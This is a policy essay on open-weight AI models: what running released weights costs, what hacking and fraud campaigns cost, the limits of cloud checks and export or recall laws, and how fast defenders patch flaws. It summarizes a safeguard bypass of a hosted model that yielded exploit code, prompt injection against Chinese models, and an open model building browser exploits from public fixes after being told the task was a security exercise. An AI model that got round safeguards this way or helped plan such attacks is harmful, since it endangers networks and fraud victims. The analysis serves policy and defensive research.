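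A model can also learn hacking by practice. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, so a developer can let the model try thousands of times and reward its successes. The model doesn't need a text that explains the technique. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly in this way. If a developer filtered out every document about hacking but published a strong coding model, others might therefore be able to train the skill back in. In biology, the equivalent check is often a laboratory experiment that takes days or weeks and needs materials and skilled people.

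The cybersecurity module in Roland and colleagues' experiment does not settle this. They measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, but a model that does this poorly could still learn to break into a computer by trial and error. A better test would take a model that codes well, remove what it learned from cybersecurity texts, let it and an ordinary model practice attacks, and compare how fast they learn.

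Even in biology, filtering protects the public only if nobody publishes an equally capable model without it. Filtering can keep a new release from adding to the biology capability already available to the public, while the model improves at everything else. This is a considerable benefit for a developer who intends to publish anyway, and it takes little extra computation, but the developer has to decide to filter before training begins.

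## How much hardware it takes to use released weights

A developer can leave some knowledge out of a model, but anyone who can run the weights can use whatever ability remains. The largest open models don't fit on any single chip, but a cloud company will rent out enough chips for tens of dollars an hour, and a customer of a shared hosting service can pay far less. Hardware is therefore a weak barrier to someone who needs the model to succeed only once, though it hinders very large operations as long as running the model stays expensive.

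### How much memory a model needs

Chips run a model quickly only if its weights sit in their own fast memory, so memory sets the smallest number of chips that will do:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters). Storing each in four bits, or half a byte, takes

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

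Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would hold that much. The chipmaker AMD (2026) added up the contents of the actual file and got 1.56 terabytes, which takes twelve H200s. The file is larger because Moonshot kept some parts at 16 bits and the four-bit parts come with extra scaling numbers.

Working memory stores information about the text the model is processing. For a single text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, AMD estimates that it takes up about 15 gigabytes on each of eight chips. This is small compared with the weights, but each additional user needs their own working memory.

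Servers usually hold eight chips, which raises the number needed in practice. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide from the makers of a free program for running models, recommends two servers of H200s. One server of eight newer B300 chips is also enough, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) calls the fit tight.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 needs less hardware. It has about 753 billion weights, stored in the standard release at roughly one byte each, so it needs around 753 gigabytes of memory, or six H200s. vLLM's guide to the model, *GLM-5.3*, describes running it on a single server with eight H200s, and lists a version that outsiders compressed to 465 gigabytes. GPUStack's *GLM 5.3 W4A8* gives instructions for running another compressed version on four chips, so that one eight-chip server holds two copies.

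All these counts assume the weights stay in the chips' own memory. A user willing to accept slow answers can keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper.

### Why only some weights are active for each word

K3 and GLM-5.3 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights belong to groups called experts, and a small part of the network routes each token to a few of them. Nearly every layer of K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. As a result, K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, less than 4 percent of its total, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. GLM-5.3 uses 39 billion per token.

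K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, by the rule of two operations per active weight. The 400-billion-weight model from the opening section needs 8 × 10¹¹ because it uses all its weights for every token. K3 therefore does about a quarter of the arithmetic per token, although it has seven times as many weights.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, but it still needs enough memory to hold all of them because the next token may be routed to different ones. Running the model therefore requires a large machine, but that machine can process a great deal of text.

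The fraud gang in the earlier example needed about ten H100s for a month to carry on a million conversations. K3 would need fewer than three to do the arithmetic in that time, but it does not fit in the memory of three H100s. The cloud company Hyperstack runs K3 on 32 H100s, which it rents out together for $64 an hour. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, those 32 chips could do the arithmetic for all million conversations in two and a half days. At a tenth of that speed, the job would take 25 days. So anyone who can run K3 on chips of this kind has enough computing power for a fair amount of fraud.

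### One user and many users

Using vLLM on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user. Adding a small model that drafts several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks all at once, raised this to 370. That is fast for the user but wastes most of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, generating 370 tokens a second would take less than 2 percent of the useful arithmetic that 16 of them can do.

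Hosting companies put many users on the same chips, so the users share the cost. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for this, according to the cloud platform Northflank. Someone who rents 32 chips from Hyperstack for private use pays about $47,000 a month even if the chips sit idle, while a customer of a shared service pays only for tokens. The minimum number of chips is mostly a problem for whoever hosts the model. An individual needs a private machine only to hide requests from the host or to run an altered version that no host offers.

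### What a long attack costs

Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated the cost of its simulated attacks on a corporate network. Each run used up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $1,190 |

The cost gap also appears on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

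These prices may be higher or lower than the seller's computing costs. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its own bills may have differed. A cheap run is worth less if the model gets stuck early, as V4-Pro did on this network.

The cost of one success matters more to an attacker than the cost of one attempt:

cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate.

K3 finished this attack in one of its ten runs for UK AISI and CAISI. If each run cost $46, as GLM-5.2's did, a completed attack would cost about $460 on average. If K3's true success rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the cost would be around $15,000. A small criminal group could afford either amount, though the defenders of a real network would probably notice the failed attempts long before the group ran out of money.

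### Which harms need scale

Fraud requires many attempts because nearly all of them fail. Suppose one in 10,000 of a gang's conversations brings in $1,000, an average of 10 cents per conversation. At the average price of GLM-5.2's tokens in AISI's runs, a 10,000-token conversation costs about half a cent. The true cost is probably higher, because those runs were long attacks in which the model mostly reprocessed earlier text, which can be done cheaply, and a larger share of a conversation is new text. But even at 2 cents per conversation, the price of computing would have to rise fivefold before the gang lost money, though a shortage of chips could limit how many conversations it holds.

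Broad intrusion, in which software agents target thousands of organizations at once, uses much more computing. With K3, the 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need about 800 H100s, a quarter of what the 400-billion-weight model would need. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip per hour, that is about $38,000 a day. A government could easily afford this, and so could a few criminal groups, but they would need a supplier with hundreds of chips to spare.

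Other harms might need only one success. If a model finds a way into a widely used program, the resulting attack is a file that can be used on thousands of computers without any more AI. So a person can do large-scale damage with little inference. GLM-5.3 built attacks of this kind from Firefox's fixes, at about $1,000 per browser version.

Help with a biological weapon would also take little computing. Someone who asked for fifty answers a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would use about 37 million tokens in a year, roughly a third as many as one of AISI's runs used.

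### What cloud providers could notice

A company that rents out chips can check who is paying, how many chips the customer wants, and for how long. If it hosts the model itself, it also handles the text and could check it for signs of an attack, although some hosts promise not to store what customers send.

An order for the agents' 800 chips would stand out if it came from an unknown customer. It would also slightly exceed the threshold of about 760 H100s in the US rule of November 2026. The 32 H100s that run K3 are about 4 percent of that threshold.

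Smaller jobs are hard to pick out from ordinary traffic. The hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so one 100-million-token attack would be at most one part in 400,000 of its daily traffic. A thousand attacks in one day from one account would be about a quarter of a percent, which the company might well notice. But an attacker could spread them over a month and ten hosts of that size, so that they made up less than one part in 100,000 of each host's traffic. To find them, a host would have to read requests or compare records with its competitors.

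The number of possible hosts is the other weakness. If one host of an open-weight model bans a user, the user can go to another, and the model's developer does not decide who may become a host. *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how Umans offered the model from its first day without a partnership with the developer, Moonshot. Identity-check rules in one country do not bind hosts in another, and a front company can pass many of the checks.

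Checks still deter careless opportunists, and payment records can help the police afterwards. The checks would protect the public better if the main hosting countries all required them and applied them to anyone using a highly capable model, however small the order. That would also mean screening a very large number of harmless customers.

### How fast a limit based on cost wears off

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work for Epoch AI. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores over three years. Scoring 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

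The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score first becomes possible and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices only halve each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task. The estimates differ partly because Zhu measured prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest option. An attacker will usually want the cheapest option that works, so Roodman and Bye's figure seems more applicable to misuse. But their benchmarks consist of short problems, and an attack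 that takes 100 million tokens may not get cheaper at the same pace. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* adds that prices of openly licensed models fell significantly less than prices in general.

Suppose that 1,000 attack runs cost $46,000 today, and that this is too much for most criminals. The table gives the cost of the same runs later. Its last column shows how long the runs would be delayed in falling to any given price by a control that makes computing ten times as expensive. If costs fall r-fold a year, the delay is ln 10 / ln r years.

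| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | Delay from a tenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $3,500 | $270 | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | $9,800 | $2,100 | 18 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, per unit of quality) | $22,000 | $11,000 | 38 months |

Chip controls would probably raise prices far less than tenfold for a customer who can choose among hosts in many countries. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, the decline would cancel even a tenfold rise in less than a year. If Zhu is right that completed tasks are no longer getting cheaper, the cost barrier could last much longer, so its value depends heavily on which trend long attacks follow.

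A fixed limit on the number of chips also becomes less effective over time, to the extent that costs fall because each task needs less computing. Smaller models also reach the same level later on home hardware, where no provider can check users. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

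## What law can still do about weights already public

On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two hosted models the company had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers and objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a minor flaw.

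Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, getting it to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a classifier, a small model that screens requests, which blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. So within 18 days the government had got a model withdrawn worldwide and the developer had repaired it for every user.

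A government could order Moonshot or Z.ai to stop serving a model from its own machines, but copies that other people have already downloaded would keep working.

Even when a government withdraws a hosted model, the same capabilities can remain available in other models. When Anthropic tried the Amazon researchers' examples on weaker models, several of the models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The opinion piece *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while others offered comparable capabilities. That may be right, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government lifted the order only after the company had added safeguards.

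Mythos 5 is a clearer case. Anthropic says it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Anthropic's partners lost access to it for two weeks, until the government let some US organizations back in. The government could take that capability away because Anthropic controlled every copy.

### A control that open releases would have weakened

The United States has tried once to control the weights of advanced models as a class, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new category of controlled technology for them, ECCN 4E091. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in approved partner countries. BIS would by default deny license applications for most other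 destinations.

The category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. BIS then exempted:

- weights that someone had already published
- closed models built on published ones, if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher
- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, with power measured in training operations.

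Leaving aside models built on published weights, a closed model therefore needed a license only if

C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C_open,

where C is the number of operations used to train it and C_open is the largest number used to train any published model. Suppose a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Every closed model trained with less than that would have dropped out of the control the same day. The limit could rise with later releases but not fall, just like the public capability floor.

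The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent added risk, since requiring a license for a model weaker than one anyone can download protects nobody. But training operations are a poor measure of how capable public models are. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations, so publishing it did not move the limit. Neither did publishing DeepSeek-R1, the release that most increased the capability available to the public. A developer could have raised the limit a long way by publishing a mediocre model trained with enormous amounts of computing, and a company that wanted to export its closed models without licenses would have had a reason to do so.

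The exemption for models built on published ones had the same weakness. DeepSeek used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations to turn V3 into R1, about a fiftieth of what the exemption allowed. Under the rule, a company could have taken a very large published model, made a comparable improvement in secret, and exported the result freely.

The rule was never really tested. When BIS wrote the criteria, it did not think any model met them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It then left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its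 non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) dates the formal repeal to November 19, 2026. The repeal was part of the same rule that restricts remote access to chips. The government can still act against one company at a time, as it did in June.

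### What Washington considered against Chinese models

Officials had started looking for ways to restrict published Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes several attempts:

- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI labs on its Entity List of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license.
- It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
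- The White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning, which would have discouraged companies from using the models without forbidding it.

Other officials, who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation, killed all of them.

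The ideas came back in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. It is also doubtful that Fable 5 contributed much to K3, since the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out on July 16.

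The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, lists the measures senior officials discussed that summer: sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, and limits on which models federal agencies could use. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds a national emergency declaration, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. A source told Axios that the real effort was "slower and more durable" than a ban and relied on procurement rules, threats of blacklisting, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

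One objection is that some of these tools do not fit the problem. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a foreign company, whereas an American who downloads a model is receiving something. Z.ai is already on the list under its earlier name, Zhipu, but has still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf built Z.ai's models into their products. This suggests that a listing does not necessarily cut off American access, although Axios' sources expected it to.

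*Regulate, Don't Ban* also argues that national security powers are the wrong way to settle a dispute over copying. It proposes that Anthropic go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission has power over physical articles, not data sent electronically, so the commission could probably do little about a download.

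Much of the resistance to restrictions was commercial. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their lead. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. American companies also had few alternatives as cheap and as good as the Chinese models. Anthropic, which says it does not want to ban open weights, asked for measures against distillation.

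The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it finished a voluntary scheme under which companies can submit closed models for government review. It has not published the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under one clause, nothing in the scheme restricts open models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

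Those negotiations had produced no known ban by the autumn. In late September, Hedlin found that what Washington should do about open weights was receiving surprisingly little attention. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The November rule on remote access was a major new restriction on Chinese developers, but it applies to chips, not weights.

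### Whom such measures would affect

The debate about Chinese models mixes two dangers, one of which is to the people who use them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that attackers can hijack these models fairly easily by hiding instructions in the text the models process. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Law can deal with this danger even after a release, because a user, such as a bank, is no longer exposed once it stops using the model.

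The other danger is that someone will use the model to attack the bank, which could happen even if the bank has stopped using the model. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each measure would work against misuse of weights that are already public, and how it might affect later releases.

| Measure | US companies and hosts | Casual misuse | The developer's next release | Determined users |
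|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Cautious ones might stop | Little effect | Slower if the developer needs US technology | No effect |
| Sanctions | Most would stop dealing with the developer | Some reduction | Less revenue, harder to buy chips | No effect |
| Hosting ban or liability | Large hosts would drop the model | Largest reduction | Less revenue and publicity | Little effect |
| Procurement rules | Agencies and contractors would stop | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
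| Public warning | Cautious ones might stop | No effect | Little effect | No effect |

Hosting companies matter most because they make a large model easy to use. Few would accept the liability the White House considered in 2025. Anthropic doubts that any provider can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so a host could hardly guarantee the security of a model developed by another company. Microsoft already warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated the Chinese open-weight models on its platform, and it leaves the safety assessment to customers.

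Sanctions would also affect the large hosts through Kimi K3's license. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3 commercially. If sanctions forbade such agreements, a large American cloud company could not lawfully host the model.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using a Commerce Department program that can block foreign technology from US networks. Under it, the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025. The department could similarly bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. But downloaded weights don't have to pass through a port as cars do, and they keep working without updates from their maker, whereas antivirus software quickly loses its value.

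Procurement rules can affect companies that don't sell directly to the government. The US standards agency NIST wrote voluntary guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and following it is now a condition of defense contracts. Tests for AI models could likewise start as guidance, become a condition of contracts, and then extend to contractors' suppliers. This would change which models a great many companies use, but it would not affect anyone who doesn't sell to the government, directly or through a contractor.

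Cutting off casual users is worthwhile, though counting users can overstate the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, and 100 of them are determined and each do 20 times as much harm as a casual user. If a hosting ban stopped 80 percent of the casual users and 5 percent of the determined ones, the number of people misusing the model would fall by 72.5 percent, to 275. If each casual user does one unit of harm, total harm would fall by only 28 percent, from 2,900 units to 2,080.

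Determined users would run the model on their own machines or turn to a host abroad. Police can still arrest them for hacking or fraud, which are crimes whatever software they use. But an arrest comes too late when one person can do harm on a huge scale in a single act.

### Europe's power to order a recall

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that every model, Chinese or American, pass safety tests before it enters the US market, and that regulators withdraw it if later tests find a flaw. The European Commission has a similar power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

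The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and those definitions show the limits the power would have. A withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers. A provider can comply by taking down its own files, and European hosts would probably stop offering the model too. A recall aims to get a product back from the people who have it, or to disable it. The provider of a downloaded model can only ask people to delete it, and anyone who ignores the request can upload it again, as people did with WizardLM 2.

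Altered versions of a model are even harder to regulate. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who uploads an uncensored version will therefore rarely count as a provider, so the Commission will rarely be able to order them to act under Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

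The recall power is likely to matter more before a release than after. A developer that sells products in Europe could lose customers and pay a large fine if the Commission later found a serious risk, so it has a reason to test the model before releasing it. A foreign developer with no European business has much less to lose and so has less reason to test.

### China's influence over the next release

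China's government could affect future open releases more than any other government, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop these companies from releasing weights. Beijing must therefore have judged DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks.

In Webster's view, Beijing benefits from open models because they put Chinese technology into companies around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to end open releases, since the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely, but thinks hacking that damaged Chinese interests might.

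On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

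BIS made the same exemption for published weights in 2025. China's draft differs on new releases because it would require a license for open-source exports of the listed technologies, though through a simplified procedure. If that requirement covers uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face, Beijing would have a formal chance to block the release of each major Chinese model before anyone could copy it.

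How much this would slow open releases depends on what "simplified" means in practice. If approval takes a few days and officials rarely refuse, little will change. If they test models for hacking ability first, they could hold up the strongest ones for weeks or months. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims. Another aim could be protecting China's technical lead over its rivals, and the two aims would sometimes require holding back different models.

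### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law requiring a license to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech, and that the government could not require its author to get a license before posting it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The free-speech argument is weaker for weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read. But researchers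 who publish weights are also sharing a scientific result that others learn from studying.

Licensing might survive even if courts decided that weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to accept the burden of proof and to allow a prompt ruling by a judge. A short mandatory test before release, with a deadline and a fast appeal, could probably be designed to meet these requirements, but an open-ended power to refuse release would be much harder to defend.

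Restricting foreign models also raises First Amendment problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad, because it burdened their right to receive it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which officials considered using against Chinese models, also forbids the president to block imports of "informational materials", which might include weights. Procurement rules carry the least legal risk because the government is only choosing what to buy.

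Courts have ruled on a file that had already spread online. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted DVDs, and film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted it. The trial judge ordered the magazine to take it down even though copies were all over the internet, reasoning that denying the studios an order would create the wrong incentives. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order because it targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. DeCSS remained easy to find on other sites.

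## Whether defenders can use the time before release

Protection from a dangerous open-weight model depends heavily on what defenders finish before its weights are released. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. A company that fixes its own software and updates it automatically can prepare in that time, but many hospitals, factories and volunteer-run projects cannot, and most defences against biological weapons take far longer.

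### The defender's timeline

Defenders who want to use a stronger hosted model first have to get access to it. Then they have to use it to find flaws, check and fix them, release the fixes, and get people to install them.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, is the best-documented attempt to use this time. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. The first partners therefore had a little under five months. Anthropic invited roughly 150 other organizations on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They had about 12 weeks at most, including the time they needed to meet security requirements before they could start.

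The table adds up typical times, in days, for a well-placed defender and a slow one. The figures come from different products, so the totals are only a rough guide.

| Stage | Well-placed defender | Slow defender |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | 0 | 56 |
| Find flaws | 30 | 30 |
| Check and fix them | 14 | 90 |
| Release the fixes | 19 | 30 |
| Install them | 11 | 60 |
| Total | 74 | 266 |

The times for finding and fixing flaws come from Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and fixing one took two weeks on average. The 90 days are the software industry's usual deadline, after which whoever found a flaw may publish it.

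Most of the other figures come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). For 18 Firefox fixes, the median time between the code becoming public and the fix being released was 19 days. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes once a month, and its Autopatch service forces companies' computers to restart on day 11. The 60 days for slow installation is an assumption, since Xiao and colleagues report only that businesses typically take "many weeks or months".

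The well-placed defender finishes in two and a half months, but the slow one takes almost nine, which is longer than the longest estimate of the lag. Access on the first day would cut the slow defender's time to 210 days, which only just fits into seven months.

Installing fixes is slow for good reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical staff often have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Factory controls and medical devices may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

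Writing a fix can also take much longer than the average suggests. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites, fixed two critical flaws. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, traces early signs of one of them to follow-up work on a 2024 audit. A safe fix required expert engineers and hard choices about compatibility with other software.

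### Finding flaws is now the easy part

Glasswing has found possible flaws in open-source software faster than people have checked, reported or fixed them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found by November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087, most without an outside check, to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 629.

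Even if the firms did all their checking in the seven months after Glasswing began, they checked only about 900 flaws a month. At that pace, checking the remaining 31,590 would take almost three more years.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed in May, observing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, only 15 more than two months earlier.

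But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The figure of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without that status. Neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, and many of the reports are recent. Still, 629 is only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

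VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. The count isn't enough to tell which, because nobody knows how many attackers would have found the same flaws on their own.

Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and they were busy before Glasswing began. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites 88,601 publicly listed flaws in all software between January and October 29, 2026, 125 percent more than a year earlier. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the team rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess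 the other nine.

Companies can spare maintainers some of this work by checking more before they send reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

People with access to the model fix security flaws much faster when they also own the code. In April 2026, after getting Mythos Preview, Firefox maker Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Companies using an Anthropic security tool with the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies working on their own code.

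There is less public evidence about what OpenAI's early-access programme, Daybreak, has fixed. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, says both programmes did a lot of good before open-weight models caught up. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes for Mozilla, though it is unclear whether this was part of Daybreak. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws that year, so one round of early access evidently does not remove every flaw from a large program, and defenders have to search again with each stronger model.

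### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

A published fix protects the people who install it but gives attackers a clue about how to attack everyone else. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can see the change to the code, often before the new version comes out.

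Few experts could work out an attack from a software fix, and it used to take them a long time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In the researchers' own tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine from 8 of 18 fixes, the first in under an hour.

In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work against the complete browser, in a study for Epoch AI summarized in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, for each version of Firefox they gave the model the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that version's release.

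Mozilla does not label these code changes as security fixes, so the model had to work out which ones were. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 was told at the start to look for fixes users had not yet received, and then worked without further help. An attack counted as successful if simply visiting a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

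GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

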